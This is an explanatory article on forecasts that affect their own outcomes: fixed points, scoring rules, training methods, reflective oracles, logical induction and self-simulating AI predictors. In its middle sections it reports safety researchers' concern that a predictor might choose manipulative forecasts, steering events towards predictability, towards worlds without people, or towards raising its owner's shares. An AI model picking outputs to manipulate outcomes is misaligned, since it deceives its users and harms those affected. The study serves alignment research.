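# Self-reference in prediction: how a learned predictor answers when the outcome depends on its own forecast

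## What does it mean for a forecast to depend on itself?

A forecast is a claim about something that has not happened yet, usually with a probability. Most forecasts do not affect the outcome they predict. A weather forecast does not change whether it rains, so a meteorologist can work out the chance of rain first and announce it afterward. But a forecast about people can change what they do if they read it. A poll can change how people vote, and a warning about a bank can lead its depositors to withdraw their money. The right forecast then depends on which forecast the forecaster gives. Social scientists began studying this problem in the middle of the twentieth century with human forecasters in mind. It now applies to machine learning too, because a system that models enough of the world will eventually have to model its own forecasts as part of that world.

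Suppose traders think a share has a 40% chance of closing higher on Friday, while a trusted forecasting system with better information calculates that the chance is 60% if it publishes nothing. When it publishes 60%, some readers buy the share, which lifts the price, and the chance of a higher close rises to 70%. The forecast was correct until publishing it changed the chance. Publishing 70% instead would also be wrong, because the higher figure would attract more buyers and raise the chance to 75%.

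A forecast can also depend on itself without influencing any readers. Suppose someone asks a language model in October what a company's annual report will say next spring, and the company drafts its annual reports with that same model. To predict the text, the model has to predict what it will itself write. That depends on what it predicts such a report would contain, which is what the October question asks. If the October answer is available when drafting begins, the model may copy it, and then almost any plausible answer would come true. Even if the company deletes the October answer, the two texts remain linked because the same model, with the same habits, produces both. Keeping the forecast secret therefore doesn't remove the dependence, as it would for a share price forecast, which affects the price only through its readers.

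### The terms

A *predictor* is a system trained to output probabilities or text that match what people later observe. Examples include a program that gives the chance of rain and a language model that continues a half-finished news story.

The *response function*, f(p), is the true probability of the event after someone announces the forecast p. For rain, f(p) is the same for every p. For the share, let f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p. These invented numbers match the story above, with f(0.6) = 0.7 and f(0.7) = 0.75.

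A *fixed point*, or self-consistent answer, is a forecast p for which f(p) = p, so that it is correct given that somebody made it. Solving p = 0.4 + 0.5p gives 0.8. If the system publishes 80%, the chance of a higher close becomes 80%. The shape of the response function determines whether a fixed point exists and whether there is only one. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe a share price with at least two: readers buy if the trusted system predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, and either prediction comes true. (An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action.)

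A *self-defeating forecast* is one whose announcement makes it wrong. The legal scholar Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of a teacher whose warning of likely failure frightens a student into studying and passing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that announcing a chance of failure p makes the real chance f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. A warning of 90% then cuts the real chance to 18%, but a warning of 50% makes it 50%. A correct forecast can therefore still exist when people react against forecasts, but it differs from the one that would have been correct if left unannounced.

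The *regress* is the chain in which predicting the outcome requires predicting the forecast, which requires predicting the outcome, and so on. In the share example it runs 60%, 70%, 75%, 77.5%, approaching 80%. Whether a predictor follows this chain depends on its *self-model*, which is whatever it represents about its own outputs. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (Maxwell, 2019) distinguishes two cases. A predictor may model itself in detail, or it may have only a fuzzy "outside view" of itself, such as a stranger might form from its track record. A rule of thumb like "this system's forecasts usually come true" does not require simulating the system, so it does not start the regress.

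A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading forecasts under which reporting one's true probability is best, so long as the forecast cannot affect the event. The usual example is the quadratic penalty, also called the Brier score: (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the average penalty works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If the forecast doesn't affect the event, the forecaster can't change the second term, which measures the event's own uncertainty. The first term is zero when p = q, so an honest forecast gets the lowest penalty. But when q = f(p), the second term also changes with the forecast, and the forecaster can lower the penalty by making the event less uncertain.

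### From bank runs to the Predict-O-Matic

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank does not hold all its deposits in cash, and it fails. Merton required the belief to be false at first and to become true through the behaviour it provoked. A fixed point does not have to start out false. For example, the forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is trivially a fixed point. Everyday usage is looser than either definition. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the recent discussion, counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling if making it raises its chances of coming true. By that standard the 60% share forecast is self-fulfilling because it makes a rise more likely, even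 though 60% is still the wrong probability.

Levmore traces scholarly interest in self-defeating prophecy to the story of Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh and saw the city spared because its people believed him and repented. Modern cases are harder to interpret. Sempere (2020) collected several in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. One is a projection from the summer of 2014 of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. The actual number was far lower, and later accounts credited the projection with helping to set off the international response. This resembles the Nineveh story, but the projection had assumed no further intervention, so the lower number did not strictly refute it. Another prominent case is the American presidential election of 2016, where confident forecasts of a Clinton victory may have kept some of her voters at home.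 Sempere calls this plausible, which seems about right, since nobody observed the same election without the forecasts.

Much of the vocabulary for this problem in machine learning comes from "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story that Abram Demski posted on LessWrong in October 2019. In the story, a company has built a machine that learns to answer questions by reducing its prediction error, and the staff argue about what it will do. An intern worries that its answers will shape events, that more than one answer will often be self-consistent, and that the machine will have to pick among them. An engineer replies that the machine does not distinguish its answer from the event it expects. Asking it how likely an event is, given that it predicts the event, is therefore the same as asking how likely the event is given that it happens, and that probability is always one. If the engineer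 is right, every answer passes the machine's own check for self-consistency, so the check cannot help it choose.

A mathematician objects that this kind of learning only moves the machine's outputs towards what has already happened. It does not search for self-fulfilling prophecies, and the outputs might circle or wander forever without reaching one. An economist then compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, where people bet on events and anyone able to cause a surprising event can profit by betting on it first. By the end of the story, part of the machine has begun to think strategically. Demski later said that he did not confidently stand behind any of the characters. The parable is best read as a list of positions, and later work has done most to clarify the intern's and the mathematician's.

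### Forecasts that people already act on

In 2019 the Predict-O-Matic was a thought experiment about a machine that predicted well enough for people to obey it. On 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and programs, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also took second and fifth place. Mantic, a London start-up, built the second-place system, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026).

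A single tournament can overstate how good its winners are, and a separate comparison on the same platform had a closer result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance, and four of them beat every individual bot. It is safer to conclude that the best bots are roughly on par with the best humans.

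A forecast can affect its own outcome if people act on it, and people do act on AI forecasts. Hedge funds and trading firms are among the most eager buyers. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane said in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting was "probably already having a small impact" on markets, because customers consult it when they trade. He was guessing about a product his company sells, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. AI forecasts also reach people outside finance. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting firms' systems next to the probabilities given by experts and the Metaculus community.

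If forecasts have only a small effect on outcomes, the response function, which describes how the outcome depends on the forecast, is nearly flat for most of these questions, and a predictor loses little by ignoring its own influence. But readers act on a forecast because they trust the predictor's record, so better predictors should face steeper response functions.

Levmore's essay gives a hypothetical example from capital markets, with the investor Warren Buffett as the oracle. Suppose Buffett buys a stock at $30 and his purchase raises the price to $33. Other investors may still reasonably buy too, since he chose this company over many others and presumably expects more than a 10% gain. Their purchases raise the price further, so the prediction fulfils itself, at least for a while.

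The opposite can happen when the oracle's followers supply an industry with its capital. If Buffett announced that he avoids private equity, the business of buying stakes in companies that do not trade publicly, because he thinks it overvalued, his followers would pull their money out. With less to spend, private-equity firms would buy only the targets they rank highest, so the forecast of poor returns would raise the return on each dollar. Levmore admits that the claim is hard to test because so many things change at once. He also expects the effect to fade with repetition, as the oracle and the market learn to anticipate each other and reach an equilibrium in which both get things right. That equilibrium is a fixed point in the vocabulary above, and Levmore presumes, without showing how, that markets will find it.

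Levmore also argues that once an audience responds to a forecast, it is no longer good evidence of the forecaster's skill. To find out which forecasters are good, he would have them make their predictions in secret. This point bears directly on how developers build predictors.

### What training on past records does

Developers of AI predictors have something close to that black box because they can test on the past. CNA reports that Mantic runs its system on historical data, grades the results and improves the system accordingly. Hindustan Times notes that developers can wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of the information available on an earlier date, and ask it the same question again under different instructions, an advantage no human forecaster has.

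Training in the narrower sense adjusts the predictor's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. The developers assemble past cases, each pairing what one could have known at the time with what happened next. For each case the predictor outputs a probability, and a scoring rule penalizes the difference between that probability and the recorded outcome. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the penalty would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over many cases. If the predictor gave 30% to a price rise that did happen, the quadratic penalty is 0.49, and the step raises its output for similar cases.

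The outcomes in past records were settled long before the predictor existed. Whether the share rose or fell, no output during training could have changed it. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the training data contain no case in which the forecast affects the outcome, so the data cannot show how the predictor will behave once its forecasts affect outcomes.

Now suppose the developers keep training the system after it has gone public, so the training data include prices that its own forecasts moved. There are two ways to calculate the slope of the penalty. The first counts every effect of changing the forecast, including the effect on the price. With f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p, the average quadratic penalty simplifies to 0.4 − 0.3p, which keeps falling as p rises. Training on that slope would drive the forecast to 100%, even though the true chance of a higher close would then be only 90%.

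The second way uses a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant during training, so that training does not adjust parameters for their effect on that quantity. With a stop-gradient on the outcome, the slope with respect to the forecast becomes 2(p − f(p)). At a forecast of 60%, the true chance is 70%, so the slope is negative and training raises the forecast. At 90%, the true chance is 85%, so the slope is positive and training lowers the forecast. The forecast settles at the fixed point, 80%.

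Ordinary training on recorded outcomes works in this second way by default, because the record holds only "rose" or "fell", with no formula for how the outcome would have changed under a different forecast. Other learning methods lack this feature. According to a comment on the Alignment Forum post *predictors as agents*, an algorithm that tries many random parameter settings and keeps the best performer would favour self-fulfilling forecasts. A gradient-based learner need not, since it only improves its predictions locally. However, a stop-gradient determines how training adjusts the parameters, not what the trained predictor computes when given a question about itself.

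### Affecting, modelling and choosing

Discussions of self-fulfilling forecasts often conflate three things. A forecast may happen to affect the world. A predictor may model that effect and account for it to make its forecast accurate. Or a predictor may choose its forecast in order to cause the effect. The share price example, with the same invented response function, shows how much these differ.

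| What the predictor does | Forecast | True chance after publication | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its effect on the price | 60% | 70% | 0.22 |
| Models the effect and outputs the fixed point | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Chooses the forecast for its effect on the score | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 80% forecast is correct. The 100% forecast is ten points too high but still gets the best score, because it makes an uncertain event nearly certain, and nearly certain events are easier to predict.

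The 60% forecast moves the market, but nothing in the predictor represents this effect. Similarly, when Buffett buys a stock for his own reasons, his followers move its price. This can do damage, but people can fix it in a familiar way, by noticing the error and correcting for it.

People who work on AI safety are most alarmed by predictors that choose a forecast for its effect. Rubi and Johannes fear a system that steers events towards whatever is easiest to predict. They note that human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may have no people in them. A system could also pursue a goal other than a good score, for example by publishing whichever forecast makes its owner's shares rise. They would prefer a predictor they call *consequence-blind*, which ignores every link between its output and the outcome when choosing the output.

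A predictor that models its own effect on the outcome raises the hardest questions, partly because consequence-blindness does not rule it out. Rubi and Johannes describe a predictor that has an accurate model of the world, including the machine it runs on, but does not identify that machine as the one producing its answer. It treats the machine as one more object to predict. To predict the share price, it models a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on. If it is sophisticated enough, it may output a fixed point of the whole chain. It would then have fully accounted for its own influence on the share price without aiming for any particular price.

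A predictor with no preference among outcomes can be hard to distinguish from a manipulative one from the outside. If the manipulative system must also make forecasts that come true, and only one forecast, say 80%, would come true if announced, both systems would publish 80%. They can differ only when there are several such forecasts, known as fixed points. In that case, something must determine which one is published, even if the predictor has no preference among them.

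## Is there always a self-consistent answer, and is there only one?

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Two papers gave mathematical replies in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all argued that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction equal to the outcome it causes.

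Their argument is easiest to follow on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the announced forecast p, the vertical axis shows the true chance f(p), and the two are equal along the diagonal. A fixed point is a point where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve cannot lie below the diagonal at the left edge, where p = 0, because no probability is less than 0, and it cannot lie above the diagonal at the right edge, where p = 1, because no probability exceeds 1. If f is continuous, meaning its curve has no jumps, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal at least once. The curve for the share price rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and crosses the diagonal at 0.8, while the curve for the frightened student falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and crosses at 0.5.

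Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several numbers, such as the vote shares of four parties. By the theorem, any continuous rule that maps each point of a solid, bounded shape, such as a disc or a cube, to a point in the same shape leaves at least one point where it was.

The philosopher Buck later thought the result depended on the regress. In his view, a correct public forecast was possible if the forecaster's successive corrections converged on some value. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. Suppose f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 90% and keeps correcting will alternate between 90% and 10% forever. Yet 50% is a correct forecast, and she could have announced it at the start.

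### What if the curve jumps?

According to Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, the theorem assumes that the predicted quantity lies between finite bounds, that the response function has a definite value at every point, and that this function is continuous. A probability always meets the first assumption because it lies between 0 and 1, so the dispute has been about the other two.

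Grunberg and Modigliani believed that the real world normally meets their conditions. Aubert objected in 1982 that elections do not. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so it cannot respond continuously to a forecast. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection in a 1998 letter to Times Higher Education, replying to the economist Steven Durlauf, who had said that it missed the point. Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

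Durlauf's argument seems stronger, at least for probabilities. Ten voters can produce only eleven results, but the chance that a candidate wins can take any value, since nobody knows exactly how each person will vote. A forecast of the vote share itself can also be nearly right. If the result follows a smooth curve, rounded to the nearest whole vote, the forecaster can announce the point where the curve crosses the diagonal and be wrong by at most half a vote.

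In *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), Øfsti and Østerberg challenged Simon's use of Brouwer on different grounds. They argued that voters treat a forecast of 42.9% much like one of 43%, so their reactions change in steps even if the forecast changes continuously. They also argued that Simon's proof depends mainly on its assumptions about society rather than on the mathematics.

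The harm a jump does depends on its direction and size. Alfred Tarski showed that if the true chance never falls as the forecast rises, as in a pure bandwagon, a fixed point exists however many jumps the curve has. A jump can prevent a fixed point only where the curve drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Say the true chance is 60% for forecasts just under 50%, and 30% for forecasts of 50% or slightly more. No forecast near 50% is right, but one just under 50% is only about ten points off. In general, the forecaster can keep her error to about half the size of the drop, so the small steps that come from rounding should add very little error.

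Henshel uses retail pricing as an example of a larger jump. Retailers charge $39.99 instead of $40 because they expect sales to drop at the round number. Harel concludes that the response to a price forecast cannot be continuous either. This is doubtful, because the drop in sales is a reaction to the price on the label. The reaction to a *forecast* of the price may not jump in the same way, depending on how producers and shops use the forecast. Harel does grant that a discontinuous curve may still meet the diagonal, and that one has to check each case.

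Economists continued to disagree about how often a self-consistent prediction exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's problem in a model where people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases.

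### What if nobody knows the curve?

A crossing point helps a forecaster only if she can find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that the forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe her, and that each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast.

In the share-price example, the fixed point depends on how much traders trust the system. The true chance is 60% when the forecast matches the traders' own estimate of 40%, and it rises by half a point for each point the forecast is above that. This puts the fixed point at 80%. If traders trusted the system half as much, each point would add only a quarter of a point, and the fixed point would drop to about 67%. If the system overestimated their trust and still published 80%, the true chance would be 70%.

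Grunberg and Modigliani answered that anyone who can predict the outcome privately must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and can therefore work out how they would react to an announcement. This holds for a forecaster whose private prediction comes from a complete theory of people's behaviour. But someone who extrapolates from past records can predict well as long as the forecasts stay private, and still not know what effect announcing one would have.

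Results from Palacio-Vera's own model weaken his objection. The model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded, and "trackers", who do the same as others, such as depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after each error. With enough hermits, the population settles into a stable equilibrium, and a forecaster who could predict it privately can also predict it publicly without knowing how far people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes her completely, a public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible.

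Harel, following the economist Bruno Frey, argues that some reactions cannot be known in advance because they are inventions. Suppose a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer who would otherwise never have thought about asteroids then invents one that can. Harel concludes that the response function is undefined in such cases, though he admits that inventions also upset forecasts nobody has read. A forecaster who gives probabilities is partly protected from this problem, because she only has to judge how likely the warning is to lead to such an invention, not foresee the invention itself. That probability may be very hard to judge, but this does not make it undefined.

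Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists without showing how to find one. His method works even when f is unknown or has jumps. The predictor forecasts one case after another, such as the risk of heart disease for a series of patients, and sees each outcome, including any effect of the forecast. An existing algorithm chooses each forecast so that the errors nearly cancel over time, both overall and on a list of tests, such as whether forecasts run too high for smokers. Training stops after n cases. The predictor then handles each new patient by picking one of its n earlier forecasting rules at random, and its average error on every test shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

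This requires many similar cases and a response that stays the same across them. It also gives accuracy only on average, which can be much weaker than a fixed point, as the case of the contrary readers below shows.

### One answer or three

Continuity guarantees at least one crossing but allows any number. There can only be one if the slope of f is below 1 in size everywhere, so that raising the forecast by a point moves the true chance by less than a point, up or down. To see why, suppose two different forecasts a and b were both fixed points. Then f(b) − f(a) = b − a, so between them the curve would have to climb with an average slope of exactly 1. It cannot do that if its slope is always smaller. (Steep downward slopes are harmless here, since a falling curve crosses the diagonal once and cannot come back to it. They matter for stability.)

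Bank runs can break this condition. Let p be the announced chance that a run will close a certain bank this month, and suppose

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³).

The curve is shaped like a stretched S. When the forecast is low, a small change in it affects few depositors, and when it is high, most of them have already decided to leave. In the middle, a small change sways many depositors.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement |
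|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 30% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 72.7% |
| 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 87.8% |

Setting f(p) = p and rearranging gives (p − 0.5)(p² − p + 0.125) = 0, whose solutions are 0.5 and, to three decimal places, 0.146 and 0.854. Each of these three forecasts would be correct if announced. One means the bank is fairly safe and another means it will probably fail, even though the bank and its depositors are the same in each case.

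The slope of this curve is 4.8p(1 − p), which is 0.6 at both outer fixed points and 1.2 at the middle one. The slope at a fixed point determines whether a small error shrinks or grows. If the forecaster means to announce 85.4% and goes one point too high, the true chance rises by only about 0.6 points, so revising her forecast towards what she observes would bring her back. Near 50%, the same revision takes her further away, because announcing 52% produces a true chance of 52.4%. A fixed point is *stable* if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and *unstable* if it is above 1 or below −1. When the slope is below −1, the errors grow while alternating between too high and too low, which can happen even if the curve has only one fixed point.

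An unstable fixed point is still a correct forecast. If she announces exactly 50%, the chance of a run is exactly 50%. Stability matters only for a predictor that reaches its answer by successive corrections, or that cannot output the exact value.

The number of correct answers depends on how strongly depositors react to the forecast. In the example, moving the forecast from 0% to 100% raises the true chance by 80 points, from 10% to 90%. If depositors reacted half as much, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4(3p² − 2p³), the slope would never exceed 0.6, so 50% would be the only correct answer, and it would be stable. For curves of this shape, there are three correct answers instead of one once the total change in the true chance exceeds two thirds (about 67 points). A forecaster whom people hardly trust may therefore have only one correct forecast, but could have three if people trusted it more.

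### Every answer, or none

In the most permissive case, f(p) = p. Suppose an organiser cannot decide whether to hold a fair on Saturday or Sunday. She asks a forecasting system how likely she is to choose Saturday, then spins a wheel weighted to match the published figure. If the system publishes 20%, the chance is 20%, and the same holds for any other figure. Every forecast is correct, so requiring accuracy does not limit what the system can publish.

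An exact match like this must be rare, but a near match causes almost as much trouble. Suppose the wheel is slightly off, so that f(p) = 0.01 + 0.98p. The slope is now below 1, so there is only one correct answer, 50%. If the constant is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the only correct answer is 100%, and if it is zero, 0%. A change of one percentage point in the organiser's behaviour moves the correct forecast by 50 points, so a predictor would need an extremely precise model of her to find the unique answer.

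At the other extreme, the forecaster must predict whether the reader will raise his hand, yes or no, and the reader can always do the opposite. If he does, neither answer is correct. Harel models the general version as a two-move game in which a scientist announces a value and an agent then sets the real value. An agent who wants the scientist to be wrong can always pick a different value.

Grunberg and Modigliani knew of this case, which they compared to matching coins when one player has to show his coin first, but thought that it "does not seem to be empirically important". Harel thinks they dismissed it too quickly. Shortages often follow government price caps, and he suggests that firms may sometimes create them on purpose, taking a loss for a season to discredit the official forecast behind the cap. He concedes that this would be hard to verify, since the firms would hide it, and that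 the shortages could have other explanations. This is thin evidence, but it is easy to imagine a reader who enjoys proving a machine's forecast wrong.

A forecaster who announces a probability can still have no self-consistent forecast. The contrary reader can raise his hand whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it down otherwise. The curve then sits at 1, drops to 0 at 50%, and never touches the diagonal. Perdomo's method handles this reader only in its own sense of success. A predictor could choose at random between a figure just under 50% and one just over it. The reader would raise his hand about half the time, and the average forecast would be about 50%, so the forecasts would look right on average. Yet whenever the forecast is just under 50%, he is certain to raise his hand. The algorithm that Perdomo works through in detail guarantees success only on tests that change continuously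 with the forecast, which excludes a test that separates forecasts below 50% from the rest.

The forecaster has no correct answer only because the reader can react in completely different ways to two almost identical forecasts. If the reader's chance of raising his hand fell in a straight line from 100% at a forecast of 49% to zero at a forecast of 51%, then a forecast of 50% would be correct. Two theories of self-referring predictors work by removing the reader's ability to distinguish so sharply between forecasts.

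### Reflective oracles

Computer scientists meet the contrary reader in the form of a program that asks what it is about to do and then does something else. No program can correctly predict this one by simulating it, because the simulation would have to include the prediction. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, get round this with an oracle in the sense used in the theory of computation: an imaginary device that programs can consult while they run, and that answers questions no program could settle for itself. (It shares only a name with the question-answering AI systems called oracles.)

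A program may ask the oracle whether a given program M will output 1 with probability greater than p. M is allowed to toss coins and to consult the same oracle, and it must eventually stop with an output of 0 or 1. A *reflective* oracle follows these rules:

- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
- if that probability is less than p, it answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

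Now let M be the contrary program. It queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 0.5, the oracle would have to return yes every time, and M would never output 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 0.5, the oracle would have to return no every time, and M would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. So 1 − x must be 0.5, which satisfies all the rules, and the oracle returns yes half the time. If M uses a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle returns yes 30% of the time and M outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

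Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys these rules for all such programs at once. They use an extension of Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's theorem to cover curves with vertical segments. The contrary reader's curve jumped from 1 to 0 without crossing the diagonal. If the oracle may answer with any probability at the threshold, a vertical line joins the two ends of the curve and crosses the diagonal.

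The result depends on M being unable to predict the oracle's coin tosses. M receives only a yes or a no, which doesn't show whether the answer was random. The oracle also makes a new toss for each query, even when a program repeats one. By contrast, a human reader who sees "50%" in print can adopt a rule for exactly that case.

The theory also assumes an ideal device that everyone shares. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that approach the right answers, though there might be no way to tell how close any guess is. Others are not even limit-computable. According to the same paper, the assumption that all the players in a game consult the same oracle is hard to justify.

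The existence proof guarantees at least one reflective oracle, but there can be several. Suppose we replace the contrary program with an agreeable one, which asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if the answer is no. The oracle can follow the rules by always answering yes to this question, always answering no, or choosing between them with a fair coin toss. These three solutions correspond to the bank's three fixed points. Games can also have several solutions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for each Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes players who rely on it behave that way. If two drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, one oracle has both keep left and another has both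 keep right.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) takes a different approach that needs no special device. It covers how a program could give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A contract on a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. The main condition on the prices is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

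Suppose each day the market opens a new contract, which pays a dollar if its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the prices stayed around 40 cents, every contract would pay, and a trader could make 60 cents a day by buying. If they stayed around 60 cents, no contract would pay, and a trader could make 60 cents a day by selling. Either way, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the price has to converge to 50 cents. Similarly, for any other threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the price of "this price is below p" converges to p.

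On any particular day, though, the contract is true if the price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. A trader who could tell which side of the line the price was on, however small the gap, would know the answer and could profit from it. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out by requiring traders' orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must therefore shift gradually between the two, and cannot exploit a tiny gap. The same requirement allows them to use Brouwer's theorem to show that suitable prices exist each day.

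Their algorithm could run on an ordinary computer in principle, but it is far too slow for practical use. The theory also puts no bound on how long the price takes to converge, so we can't use it to work out how close the price will be to p on any given day. And the ban on unlimited profits does not always narrow a self-referring question to one answer. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if its own price is *above* 50 cents. The contract pays if its price is close to a dollar and is worthless if its price is close to zero, so in both cases a trader who bets against the market loses money.

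## How could a predictor work out an answer that depends on its own answer?

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, and logical induction is far too slow to run. A trained predictor asked about the bank has to output a number with limited computing power. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a language model's training text probably includes examples of people who forecast the future while allowing for the effect of their own forecasts. The model could therefore learn to reason this way even though none of its own forecasts affected that text.

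They sketch a few forms this reasoning might take, and the online discussion that followed the Predict-O-Matic story in 2019 adds others. The bank is a good test case for all of them because its response function, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³), has three fixed points, at 14.6%, 50% and 85.4%.

### Simulating itself to a limited depth

If two programs each run the other to predict what it will do, neither ever finishes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives this as an example of a problem caused by self-reference. A predictor that simulates itself gets stuck in the same kind of loop, even with no other program involved. John Maxwell (2019) called this a hall of mirrors in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. The predictor he describes models the world coarsely and adds detail wherever it matters most to the question, so the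 loop starts when what matters most is its own next forecast.

One way out is to stop at some depth, which Hubinger and colleagues list as a possibility. At the bottom of the stack, the predictor puts in a guess instead of another copy. The copy above works out the chance of a run if depositors read that guess, and forecasts that. The next copy up works out the chance if depositors read the new forecast, and so on to the top. This amounts to applying f to the first guess once per level. For the bank, two first guesses give:

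| Levels | Starting from 45% | Starting from 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| 3 | 41.5% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| 20 | 14.8% | 85.2% |

The answer depends on the first guess and the number of levels. Two guesses ten points apart end up 70 points apart after twenty levels, one close to the fixed point at 14.6% and the other close to the one at 85.4%. A predictor that stops after three levels gives an answer near its first guess.

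Adding levels can make the forecast worse for a while. If the predictor announced its original guess of 45%, the true chance would be 44%, an error of one point. After eight levels the forecast is 31.0%, and announcing it would make the true chance 28.3%, an error of 2.7 points. The predictor needs fifteen levels to do better than its original guess.

In the share-price example, where f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p, each level halves the distance to the fixed point, so ten levels bring any first guess to within a tenth of a percentage point of 80%. With f(p) = 1 − p, adding levels never helps, because the forecasts alternate between p and 1 − p.

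Each copy must also be weaker than the one above it, because a machine can't fully simulate another that is as powerful as itself and still have computing power to spare. If each copy has half the power of the one above, the tenth has less than a thousandth of the original's. The effect on the forecast again depends on the slope of the curve. In the share-price example, an error of eight points in a copy's forecast three levels down changes the final forecast by only one point. Near the middle of the bank's curve, each level enlarges an error by up to a fifth, so a crude copy at the bottom could move the answer from one outer fixed point to the other.

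Maxwell's follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how a predictor might do all this by accident. Its example is a predictor that crashes whenever it runs out of computing power. If the predictor estimates its own resources accurately, the top level will probably crash first and produce no forecast. But if it underestimates them, it simulates a smaller machine, which makes the same mistake and simulates a still smaller one, until a copy near the bottom crashes. The copy above that one forecasts a world in which the predictor has crashed, and this forecast serves as the first guess for the levels above.

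Maxwell writes that every layer then moves the forecast one step closer to a fixed point. This is true for the share price but not for f(p) = 1 − p. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 45% first has to move away from the nearest fixed point.

Behavioural economists use the same procedure, which they call *level-k reasoning*, to describe how people play games. In the "beauty contest", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, so level-0 picks average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level 0 and picks 33, a level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and picks 22, and so on. The picks approach 0 as the level rises, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. People often pick a higher number, which suggests that they stop after a few levels.

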